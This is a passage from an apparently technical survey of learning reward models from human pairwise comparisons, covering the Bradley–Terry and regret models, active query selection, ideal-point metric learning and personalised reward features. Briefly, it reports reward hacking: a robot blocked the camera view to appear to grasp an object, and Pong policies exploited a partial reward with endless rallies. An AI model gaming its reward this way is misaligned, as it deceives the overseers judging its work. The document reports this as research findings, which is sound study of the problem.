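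Christiano and colleagues made one change to this formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. The change allows for people sometimes choosing the worse clip through inattention, even when the difference is obvious.

The network for the robots had two hidden layers of 64 units. For Hopper, with 11 sensor readings and three motor commands as inputs, it had about 5,200 parameters, nearly six times the number of answers. The researchers therefore penalised large parameters. They held back part of the data and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on that part between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

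They also trained three networks instead of one, each on a different random resample of the answers, and averaged their normalised rewards. This group of networks, called an ensemble, also helps to choose the next question. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three predictions vary most. If the networks put the chance of choosing the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the answers so far don't show which clip the person prefers. If all three put it at 0.5, they all predict that the clips are about equally good, so the pair gets a low priority. Under the volume-removal rule for linear rewards, such a pair would have been ideal.

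Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more of the predicted reward. The new policy's behaviour supplies new clips to compare. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the initial random policy, and the rest came during training at a gradually falling rate. The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the computer ran much faster than real time.

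### Who compared the clips

Christiano and colleagues used human answers in three groups of experiments, but few of these involved a single person judging by their own standard.

| Task | Who compared the clips | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper doing backflips | The authors | 900 |
| Half-Cheetah robot running on one leg | The authors | 800 |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | The authors | About 1,300 |
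| Standard Reacher and Cheetah robot tasks | One author | 700 per task |
| Six other standard robot tasks | Contractors | 700 per task |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game |

The paper credits "the authors" with judging the backflip, while OpenAI describes a single human evaluator. In the Atari games, several contractors could contribute judgements to the same training run, and Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between them as a possible source of error. The remaining experiments, including all the tests of design choices, used artificial answers computed from the task's true reward.

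On the standard robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of artificial answers or slightly worse, and often matched 40% fewer artificial answers. Each of these results comes from a single run with human answers.

The contractors also worked from written rules. For the standard Hopper task, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, using height as a tiebreaker. Their answers therefore measure how well people apply a given standard. The backflip comes closer to one person's own idea of good behaviour, but it could be judged only from videos because there was no true reward to compare it with. About 900 answers from a person were enough to produce recognisable behaviour, but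 this doesn't show that the network recovered that person's reward function.

### Summed reward or regret

The formula for the loss assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the reward within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip begins and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher summed reward, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the crash falls outside the first.

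Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. In a task without chance events,

regret(clip) = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that point on. Regret is zero if every action in the clip is optimal, and positive otherwise. The probability of choosing clip 1 is then σ(regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1)).

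The difference matters in a small example similar to one of theirs. A robot in a hall can leave by a direct exit and lose 10 points, or leave through a side room in two steps that carry equal penalties. The side room is better if the penalty is 1 point per step, for a total of 2, but the direct exit is better if it is 9 points per step, for a total of 18.

Suppose a person compares one-step clips and always prefers the one with the higher summed reward. The person will prefer any step through the side room to the direct exit, whether that step loses 1 point or 9, because the direct exit loses 10. The answers are the same in both cases, so no number of them can show which route is better.

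| Cost of each side-room step | Best route | Regret of stepping into the side room | Regret of taking the direct exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Side room | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | Direct exit | 8 | 0 |

A person who judges by regret prefers the step into the side room in the first case and the direct exit in the second, so their answers show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to build such an example for clips of any fixed length.

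Bradley–Terry noise would also solve the problem in this example, because the person would choose the side-room step over the exit almost always if the step's penalty is 1 and only 73% of the time if it is 9. But noise does not reveal the constant that cancels out of the answers, which can make an agent avoid its goal forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided that problem by giving all episodes the same length. With one-step clips, if the person judges by summed reward, the answers also contain no information about the discount factor, which measures how much less later rewards count than immediate ones.

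### What the regret theorem requires

A preference model describes how a reward function produces answers. Knox and colleagues define when such a model is identifiable. Suppose it generates answers from a true reward function and discount factor, and every possible pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that best fits those answers has exactly the same optimal policies as the true combination. This must hold for every task, clip length and true reward.

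They prove that regret is identifiable in this sense. The proof assumes only that a person chooses the clip with lower regret more than half the time, and chooses either clip equally often when the regrets are equal. The best-fitting reward function must then rank all clips in the same order as the true one. Regret is never negative and is zero only for optimal clips, so the optimal clips are those at the top of the ranking. The actions in these clips are the optimal actions, which together determine the optimal policies.

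The theorem requires unlimited and exhaustive comparisons, and a learner that can consider every possible reward function. Nine hundred comparisons are far from exhaustive for a robot with continuous movements. The person must also be able to recognise optimal behaviour, which is difficult when nobody knows the best way for a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Even then, the theorem guarantees the right optimal policies for that task, but not the sizes of the rewards.

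### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which account describes people better. They first taught the participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses some for every step. The researchers described the points as dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

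Regret predicted these answers better than summed reward, with an average loss of 0.573 against 0.620. Always guessing 50–50 gives 0.693. The two models typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 56% and 54%, so both left most of the variation unexplained. A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the value of the start, the rewards in the clip and the value of the end, reached 0.548. It gave the end almost as much weight as the rewards, but the start only about half as much. People's answers therefore depended on more than the rewards in the clip, though not exactly as the regret formula assumes.

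The researchers then fitted reward functions to the answers and computed the best policy for each. With all 1,812 answers, both methods led to near-optimal driving. When they split the answers at random into sets of about 18 to 90, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than summed reward did. The largest difference appeared when they used only the 1,437 answers from the first stage of the study. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, regret scored 0.999 and summed reward scored −12.7.

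That failure came from clips that ended early, which the researchers had added in a second stage to help the summed-reward method. In the first stage, both clips in a pair always contained the same number of steps before the game ended, so adding a constant to every step's reward did not affect the fit. Removing only the pairs with early-ending clips brought the score back to −12.7.

This experiment pools answers from 50 people about a reward the researchers had taught them, so it shows how people tend to judge clips but does not recover anyone's own preferences. Instructions may also change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only what happens in the clip, which should bring the answers closer to summed reward. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, wrongly assuming regret did more harm than wrongly assuming summed reward. Regret is also harder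 to compute, because V* depends on the reward function the learner is still estimating. Knox and colleagues approximated V* with a set of precomputed policies, which is feasible on a small grid but harder for a robot.

### A method for a single annotator and 60 questions

Most later methods keep the summed-reward formula and try to reduce the number of questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, a method designed mainly to learn a single annotator's preferences. Like the linear methods, it keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after every answer. For a network with 5,000 parameters, even a simple bell-shaped distribution would need a table of 25 million numbers to describe how the parameters vary together. PreferenceEKF avoids this by letting the parameters vary in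 only 200 directions.

To find these directions, the algorithm first trains the network on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, extracts the main directions in which the snapshots differ. Every network that the algorithm considers then has the form

θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is the last snapshot, A contains the 200 directions and z says how far to move along each. The table now needs only 40,000 numbers.

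After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the distribution. This is a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It moves the average value of z by

K · (y − ŷ),

where y is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the predicted probability of that choice. The factor K is large in directions that are still uncertain and that affect the prediction. The algorithm then draws 100 networks from the updated distribution and picks the next pair by information gain, the rule that favours questions whose answers are hard for the algorithm to predict but easy for the person to give. It doesn't need to retrain on earlier answers, whereas an ensemble does.

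Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each after the initial eight. An artificial annotator answered them and got roughly 5% to 15% wrong. Over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers significantly better than an ensemble of five networks and two other common methods. It matched a fourth method that took about 13 hours per run. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, and the ensemble took about five times as long as that. In a smaller test with five networks for each method, PreferenceEKF typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 80%, and the ensemble gave it about 60%. With 100 networks each, the figures were about 77% and 73%, so part of PreferenceEKF's advantage comes from the amount of computation a large ensemble needs.

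### Choosing questions or drawing them at random

Little of PreferenceEKF's advantage came from choosing the questions. With artificial answers, it did slightly but not significantly better when it chose them than when it drew them at random (p = 0.077). Choosing questions did significantly help the ensemble. When PreferenceEKF chose questions by disagreement between networks, as Christiano and colleagues did in the backflip experiment, it did no better than with random questions. They had already found that this rule made learning worse on some tasks.

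Zhou and Biyik also used answers that other researchers had collected from a crowd of human annotators. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a model of one person can't represent. This is plausible because a question chosen to resolve a doubt about one person's reward is less useful if someone else answers it. But real people may also make mistakes that the artificial annotator did not. A test with many answers from one real person could distinguish between the two explanations, but they did not run one.

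Results elsewhere are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that selecting comparisons gave little or no benefit over drawing them at random when tuning language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper tested only one selection strategy, and suggests that the models' prior training and varied candidate answers left little to gain from selection.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people using assistive robots and tested a rule for choosing questions that also takes into account what the robot still has to learn about how the user's body responds to it. The algorithm learned the users' rewards significantly more efficiently with this rule than with information gain. However, the conditions were favourable, because the simulated users' rewards came from the same family of smooth functions that the learning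 method assumes. Each question also takes time, because the person has to try a new robot setting. At the two minutes per question that Park and Collins assume, 200 questions would take one person almost seven hours.

### Outside the compared clips

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an answer about one pair affects the predictions for all items, because the same weights apply everywhere. A flexible network has no such constraint. Its loss depends only on the rewards it gives to moments in the compared clips, so two networks that agree on those moments fit the answers equally well, even if they disagree everywhere else. Elsewhere, the reward depends on the network's design, its initial parameters and the penalty on large parameters. A network usually gives similar rewards to similar situations, so the answers still have some influence on situations like those in the clips, but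 less on situations that differ more.

Even within the clips, the answers don't determine the reward for each moment. A robot clip contained 15 to 60 moments, depending on the task, so comparing 900 pairs of clips covers at least 27,000 moments. Each answer indicates only which clip probably has the larger total reward. The network can divide that total among the clip's moments in many ways, limited only by the overlap between clips and the similarity of their moments.

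These gaps matter more once a policy is optimised against the network. Suppose a robot can behave in 1,000 ways that are all equally good, and the network's errors in rating them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With only ten behaviours, the figure would be about 1.5. Optimisation therefore tends to select behaviour that the network overrates, and the largest errors are likely to be for behaviour very different from the clips the person has judged.

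When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network only on comparisons from the start of training, some of the resulting policies for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduces the problem, because the person's judgements of new behaviour can correct the network's mistakes. The learned reward function is still fitted to the situations this policy reached, so a very different policy may need new comparisons.

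New comparisons do not help if the person misjudges what is in the clip. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators rewarded this, and the network accurately learned their mistaken judgement. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

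Better predictions of a person's answers also do not guarantee better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from all their methods, and the policies performed about equally well even though the rewards differed considerably in how well they predicted answers. Most matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. But these policies learned from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, which gave them less opportunity than Hopper had to exploit errors in the reward outside the compared clips.

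## An ideal point for each person and a shared sense of similarity

When a student prefers replies of about 300 words, the weighted sum needs a suitable feature, such as the squared distance from 300, but the analyst may not know the preferred length in advance. The ideal-point model, which Clyde Coombs introduced in psychology in 1950, estimates it from the comparisons. The model assumes that each person has an ideal point, the position in feature space of the item they would like best, and that they choose whichever item is closer to it. *As you like it* (2018) points out that too much of a feature can then be as undesirable as too little.

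To apply the model, an analyst needs to know how people measure distance. One missing example might bother them as much as 200 extra words, or as much as 20. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, learn this from the comparisons as well. They assume that everyone in a group has the same sense of how similar two items are, and that people differ only in their ideal points. The squared distance between an item x and an ideal point u is

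dist²(x, u) = (x − u)ᵀ M (x − u),

where M is a symmetric table of numbers with one row and one column for each feature. The numbers on its diagonal set how much each feature counts, and the others set how pairs of features interact. Statisticians call this a Mahalanobis distance, and M is the metric. An item's reward is minus its squared distance from the ideal point.

Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, so M is a single number m. If m is 0.5 and the student's ideal length is 3, replies of 100, 200 and 500 words have rewards of −2, −0.5 and −2. The student prefers 200 words to 500 and is indifferent between 100 and 500.

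### Making the problem linear

For two items x and y, the difference between their squared distances from u is

δ = xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2uᵀM(x − y).

The last term multiplies two unknowns, M and u. Canal and colleagues remove the product by defining v = −2Mu, which gives

δ = xᵀMx − yᵀMy + vᵀ(x − y).

This equation is linear in M and v. After solving for both, the analyst can recover the ideal point as u = −½M⁻¹v, provided M gives some weight to every direction in feature space. If a feature has no effect on anyone's choices, the analyst cannot recover anyone's ideal level of it.

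Suppose we could measure δ exactly for the student. Comparing 200 words with 500 gives −1.5, and comparing 100 with 200 gives 1.5. The two equations are

−21m − 3v = −1.5 and −3m − v = 1.5,

and their only solution is m = 0.5 and v = −3. The ideal length is therefore 3/(2 × 0.5) = 3, or 300 words.

The reward is still a weighted sum, but the features now also include the squares and products of the original ones. The weights on these added features come from M, so they are the same for everyone, and only the weights on the original features, which come from v, differ from person to person.

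### Counting the unknowns

With d features, the symmetric table M contains D = d(d + 1)/2 different numbers, and each person's v contains d. Learning both from one person therefore requires D + d independent measurements. With ten features, D is 55 and the total is 65.

These measurements must also involve at least D + d + 1 different items. If we know δ exactly for A and B and for B and C, we can add the two to get δ for A and C, so measuring that pair adds no information. Independent comparisons therefore can't form a loop, and 65 comparisons without a loop involve at least 66 items.

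Canal and colleagues prove that, for a single person, D + d comparisons without a loop are also sufficient to determine M and v with probability 1 if the items' features are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. An analyst doesn't need to plan the comparisons, since a constant multiple of D + d random pairs is enough with high probability if the number of items is also of that order. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, had already proposed an algorithm for learning one person's ideal point and metric together, but without a guarantee of this kind.

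A group of K people has D + dK unknowns in total, because they share one metric. Each person must then supply d + D/K measurements on average. For ten features, the cost of the metric soon becomes small:

| People | Unknowns in total | Measurements per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 105 | 21 |
| 55 | 605 | 11 |
| 550 | 5,555 | 10.1 |

If the 55 people each had their own metric, they would need 3,575 measurements between them instead of 605.

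In addition to the required total number of comparisons, every person must supply at least d independent measurements, since nobody else's answers depend on that person's ideal point. The pooled comparisons must also be enough to determine M and v if one person had made them all, so the group still needs 66 items. Canal and colleagues show that these conditions are not sufficient by constructing a questionnaire that meets all of them and still fails.

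They also give a sufficient condition. It sets aside d independent comparisons from each person to locate that person's ideal point, which leaves D comparisons across the group for the metric. Those D comparisons must have an order in which each one introduces a new item, whichever person's d comparisons come before them. If the items are drawn at random, the solution is then unique with probability 1. Some questionnaires satisfy this condition with the minimum numbers of items and measurements. Canal and colleagues conjecture that random pairs also work for groups.

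All these counts assume that the student can report exactly how much closer one reply is to the ideal than another, such as 1.5 units, which no person can do.

### Items that reveal nothing

Even exact measurements can be useless if the items are badly placed. In a counterexample by Canal and colleagues, there are as many items as features, and each item has one unit of a different feature and none of the others. With three features, the items are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The metric gives every feature the same weight a, and each person's ideal point is (b, b, b), where b can vary by person.

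Every item is then at the same squared distance, a((1 − b)² + 2b²), from the person, so δ is zero for every pair. Someone who wants none of the features gives the same answers as someone who wants ten units of each. Comparisons between these items cannot determine a or anyone's b, no matter how many are collected or from how many people. With three features, the count above requires at least ten items, and this example has only three. Adding items that combine the features in different proportions would solve the problem.

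### Learning from ordinary choices

In practice, people only say which item they prefer, and sometimes they choose the one further from their ideal point. The analyst then fits M and v to these choices, as in logistic regression. Canal and colleagues prove one guarantee about prediction and another about recovery.

The prediction guarantee compares the fitted model with the best possible model of the same form. If N is the total number of answers, and the people and pairs are chosen at random, the fitted model's expected loss is higher by at most about

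√((d² + Kd)/N),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Keeping this small takes on the order of d + d²/K answers per person, which matches the count for exact measurements. With at least about d people, each needs to give only on the order of d answers. If the metric depends on just r directions in feature space, on the order of r answers each are enough, although the proof then requires on the order of d² people.

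The guarantee shows how the number of answers needed grows, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of that number. Guessing 50–50 has a logistic loss of 0.69. With ten features, 55 people and the parameter sizes that Canal and colleagues suggest, the full formula guarantees an excess logistic loss below 0.1 only after more than a million answers per person.

Recovering M and v requires more assumptions. The ideal-point model must be true, and the analyst must know the function that turns δ into a choice probability, such as the logistic function. With at least D + d + 1 randomly drawn items, the squared errors in M and v are then bounded by a quantity proportional to 1/√N, so the estimates are consistent for a fixed group of people. Halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many answers, compared with four times for the weights of a linear reward. The bound also includes a factor that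 depends on how the items are arranged, and Canal and colleagues do not determine how this factor changes with the number of features.

The theorem uses the same probability function for everyone, so it assumes that people who share a metric also answer equally consistently. If one student has the same sense of similarity as the others but answers more erratically, fitting that student's choices would require a smaller M, which the shared metric doesn't allow.

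The model also assumes that a larger difference in distance always makes a choice more reliable. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), which develops a way to choose questions for locating one user's ideal point, disputes this. It argues that people find two very similar items hard to tell apart, but may also answer unreliably when the items have too little in common. If the noise setting is constant, the model favours questions about items that are far apart, which people may answer unreliably.

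### A test on colour preferences

Canal and colleagues tested their method on colour preferences that other researchers had collected. Each of 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colours twice, once in each order, giving 1,332 answers per person. The method described each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. These three features come from CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different. In each of 30 random splits of the data, the method learned from up to 300 answers per person and predicted the other 1,032.

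One baseline kept the ordinary CIELAB distance and learned only the ideal points. Its predictions were much less accurate, so distances that reflect how people see colours do not match how they choose between them. The learned metric gave most of its weight to lightness.

The other baseline learned a separate metric for each person. With fewer than about 20 answers per person, the shared metric was slightly more accurate, and with many more answers the separate metrics were more accurate. Canal and colleagues report the accuracies only as curves on a graph. The pattern is consistent with the number of unknowns in each model. With three features, a separate model for each person has only nine unknowns, and sharing the metric reduces this to just over three per person. The pattern also suggests that people judge similarity differently, so a shared metric eventually limits how well the model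 can predict an individual's choices.

Sharing should matter more when there are more features. In a simulation with ten artificial people and ten features, the shared method predicted choices far better than using a separate metric for each person. The conditions were favourable, because the people shared a metric and the researchers used the true parameters to tune each method.

Canal and colleagues warn that the shared metric may fit the majority of a mixed population and serve others badly, so they recommend checking the worst-served users as well as the average. A Mahalanobis distance may also be too simple, because it depends only on squares and products of the features. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) proves guarantees for a more flexible family of distances, but for questions about which of two items is more similar to a third, rather than which one a person prefers.

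### When people give too few answers

When there are thousands of features, few people will give even d answers. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that, in general, the metric cannot be determined by combining a few answers from each of many people. If each person gives d or fewer answers, every possible metric fits the data perfectly, even with infinitely many people and exact measurements.

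The student's replies show why. They involve one feature, so d is 1. A single measurement, the −1.5 for 200 words against 500, fits m = 0.5 with an ideal length of 300 words, but it fits m = 1 with 325 words and m = 0.1 with 100 words equally well. A second student's single answer adds an equation but also another unknown ideal length, which can again adjust to any m. In general, each person's v has d numbers, which can fit d answers whatever the metric, so a person contributes information about M only from the (d + 1)th answer onwards. Ordinary choices provide no more information, because their probabilities depend only on δ.

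The theorem requires that, for any d or fewer comparisons without a loop, the differences between the compared items be linearly independent. Items placed at random satisfy this condition with probability one. Real items may be less random, however, and Wang and colleagues show that certain regularities make the metric identifiable again.

Suppose three groups of replies differ from a standard reply in different ways. The first varies only the number of examples, the second varies only the length, and the third adds one example for every extra hundred words. Each group lies on a line in feature space, so someone who compares replies within only one group faces a problem with a single feature, and two exact measurements determine the metric along that line. The first group gives the weight on examples, M₁₁, and the second gives the weight on length, M₂₂. The third gives M₁₁ + 2M₁₂ + M₂₂, from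 which we can calculate the interaction M₁₂. Together, the groups determine the whole metric without anyone giving more than two answers.

The same approach works when items fall into groups that each lie in a subspace of r dimensions, such as categories of products that vary in only a few ways. Each person gives at least r + 1 answers about one group, and an algorithm combines the groups' metrics into one. There must be enough groups to determine every entry of M. With ten features and groups that lie on lines, this requires at least 55 groups and two answers per person. Without this structure, each person would need to give more than ten answers to contribute anything.

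This method does not recover the individual's ideal point. Someone who compares only replies in one group reveals the point on that group's line closest to their ideal, which Wang and colleagues call a phantom ideal point. For example, a student who compares only replies of the standard length reveals the best number of examples at that length. That is enough to predict the student's choices within the group, but not to find their ideal length. Locating the full ideal point takes at least d measurements from that person, even when the metric is known. Other people's answers can replace a person's missing answers about the metric, but not about the ideal point.

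With binary answers, the guarantee is weaker. If K people each give m answers about an r-dimensional group, the bound on the squared error of that group's metric is on the order of

√((r² + Kr)/(mK)).

As the number of people grows, this approaches √(r/m) instead of zero, so the theorem requires more answers per person no matter how many people there are. In simulations with ten features and 80 lines, however, two noisy answers per person were enough for good estimates of the metric. The method also worked when the items lay close to the lines but not exactly on them. But all the people were artificial, and the researchers knew which items belonged together. Finding such groups among real items is left for later work.

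### Mixing a few typical people

Another way to reduce the number of answers is to restrict where ideal points can lie. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, apply this idea to reward models for language and image generators. They assume that every person's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes:

u = w₁p₁ + … + w_J p_J,

where p₁ to p_J are the prototypes, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The prototypes are the same for everyone, so only the weights are personal. If one prototype wants 200 words and another wants 600, the student who wants 300 has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With two prototypes, a person is described by a single number, however many features there are.

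In a version called PAL-A, a shared neural network converts each prompt and response into a point in a new space, and the reward falls as the squared distance from the person's ideal point grows. If the network is a single linear layer that multiplies its input by a matrix A, this is the model of Canal and colleagues with M = AᵀA and restricted ideal points. In PAL-B, the ideal also depends on the prompt, since the same person may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. The reward measures how closely the direction of the response matches that of the ideal.

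For the linear version of PAL-A, Chen and colleagues prove that on the order of J answers per person, rather than d, are enough to predict new choices. The result requires at least on the order of d² people, or about a million for a network with 1,000 features. A new person also needs on the order of J answers once the shared part is accurate.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL-B with two prototypes correctly predicted 92.8% of new choices by people in the training data, and 91.6% of choices by new people after ten answers from each. Another personalised method scored 91.0% and 55.3% respectively. Much of the gap for new people arises because the other method gives them all the same generic model instead of adapting to their answers.

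The preferences in this test were artificial labels based on length. A majority always preferred the longer summary, and a minority preferred the shorter. Ten answers were therefore enough to tell which group a person belonged to, but this is much easier than learning an individual's taste.

An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), used the choices of the workers who had actually judged the summaries. Accuracy on new choices was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so allowing people to differ barely changed accuracy. The workers had followed strict written criteria, and the project had kept only those who agreed sufficiently with the researchers. Choices were similarly uniform in the training part of Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between generated pictures, where different users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one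 of them had judged. Such data can hardly show whether PAL captures personal taste, because the collection methods removed most of the differences between people.

PAL also cannot represent someone whose ideal falls outside the range of its prototypes. If the prototypes have ideal lengths of 200 and 600 words, every weighted average lies between those lengths. For a student who wants 100 words, the closest available ideal is 200, and more answers from that student cannot change this while the prototypes stay fixed.

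## Features learned from many people, weights learned from one

In PAL, each person's weights must form an average. If the weights can take any value, the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the student who liked examples and disliked length. Here, though, a neural network learns the features from many annotators' comparisons, so nobody has to write them down. A new user's own comparisons only have to determine that user's weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) call this a reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

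### Training and adaptation

For person h, the reward of response y to question x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where φ is a network with d outputs, which are the features, and w_h is a list of d user weights. Everyone shares the network, and each person has separate weights. The training data must show which comparisons came from the same annotator, although a number can stand in for the annotator's name.

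Suppose the network outputs two features, and one reply's features exceed another's by Δ = (1, 2). For an annotator with weights (1, −0.5), the reward gap is 1 − 1 = 0, so the model gives the first reply a 50% chance of being chosen. For an annotator with weights (1, 0.5), the gap is 2 and the chance is 88%. If the first annotator chooses the first reply, training makes that choice more probable by moving the annotator's weights a small step in the direction of Δ and the feature difference a small step in the direction of the weights. Each step is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so the same answer from the second annotator has less effect (0.12 against 0.5). All the annotators' answers train the same network, so training favours features that help explain many people's choices.

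Adapting to a new user is simpler than training. The network stays fixed, and logistic regression finds the user's weights, as it does when an analyst has measured the features. This regression has no misleading local optima, but training does because the features and weights multiply each other, so different starting values can lead to different results. Barreto and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model as the network. In most of their experiments it had 32 features, so each new user added only 32 weights.

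### What training can determine

Different features and weights can produce the same rewards. Suppose one network's features are the number of examples and the length in hundreds of words, and another's are the sum of these two numbers and the first minus the second. A reply with three examples and 400 words has features of (3, 4) in the first network and (7, −1) in the second. The student's weights are (1, −0.5) in the first and (0.25, 0.75) in the second, so the reward is 3 − 2 = 1 in the first and 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 in the second. Any person's weights in the first network can be converted into weights in the second that give every reply the same reward, so no comparison can show which network is right.

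In general, we can multiply the features by any invertible matrix R if we multiply everyone's weights by the inverse of its transpose:

(R⁻ᵀw) · (Rφ) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w · φ.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point this out for PReF, their version of the model. They found that the features or weights tended to grow very large during training and traced this to the freedom to choose R. Penalizing large weights made training more stable.

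The reward is unaffected, but neither a single learned weight nor the distance between two people's weights means much on its own. Suppose three people have weights of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 2) on examples and length. The first person is closer to the second than to the third. If we measure length in units of 25 words instead of 100, the weights on length shrink to a quarter. The third person's weights become (1, 0.5), and the first person is now closer to the third, although nobody's preferences have changed. The effect of a penalty on the new user's weights also depends on such choices, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight, which the penalty hardly affects. With few answers, two networks that are equivalent in theory can therefore give the same user different rewards.

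Annotators must also differ enough for the network to separate the features. If every annotator's weights are a multiple of (1, −0.5), a single feature, examples minus half the length, explains all their choices. The network then has no feature that fits a new user who cares only about length. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) assumes in its theory that everyone's reward combines a common representation with a personal list of parameters. It also assumes that the annotators differ enough for their lists to span the whole parameter space, which takes at least d annotators for d features.

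If the feature differences also span all d dimensions and we know each annotator's reward gap for every pair, we can identify the features and weights up to the matrix R. The features, like rewards, can also shift by any amount that depends only on the question.

### More annotators or more answers from each

A model may fit its training annotators well but predict other people's choices badly. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between a model's average loss on the training data and its expected loss across the population. They scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With m annotators drawn at random and n answers from each, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

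(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person.

The formula comes from the variance of the average training loss, which is

V_between/m + V_within/(mn).

More answers from the same annotators reduce only the second term. The first term remains because the annotators may be unrepresentative, which more answers from them can't correct. More annotators reduce both terms. If the total number of answers, mn, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only increasing m lowers the variance. The bound is therefore lowest with one answer from each annotator.

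To see the size of the effect, suppose that V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05:

| Annotators | Answers from each | Total answers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.067 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 60 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.008 |

Unlimited answers from 60 people give a worse bound than ten answers from each of 600 people. If everyone had the same preferences, a personal model would have no advantage over a common one, and Barreto and colleagues show that it would generally need more data.

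This bound applies to a model fixed in advance. A second bound, for the model that training selects, also depends on how many models training could have selected. Barreto and colleagues' general limit on this number is so large that, for 500 people, 1,000 questions and eight possible responses, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after more than 100 million draws of an annotator. They also derive a tighter bound for a simpler class of models. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding how to divide a budget than for deciding how large it should be.

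When dividing the budget, it makes sense to recruit many annotators, but each of them, like each new user, must answer enough questions to reveal something about their weights. With one answer per annotator, almost any features would fit the data perfectly, because each annotator's weights are free to match that one answer. As with the shared metric in the ideal-point model, an annotator contributes information about the features only from the (d + 1)th answer onwards, unless a penalty or some other assumption restricts the weights. Barreto and colleagues apply their bound to new users by treating adaptation as part of the model, so everyone the model is tested on must first supply a separate set of answers.

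### Artificial users with 13 likes and dislikes

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues created artificial people who judge responses by 13 features. Some are simple, such as the length of the response and the share of its characters that are vowels. Others depend on grammar or meaning, such as the share of words that are adverbs or that are synonyms of words in the question. Each person likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible people. Each person always chooses the response with the higher reward. The network received only the text of the responses and the people's choices, so it had to learn useful features itself.

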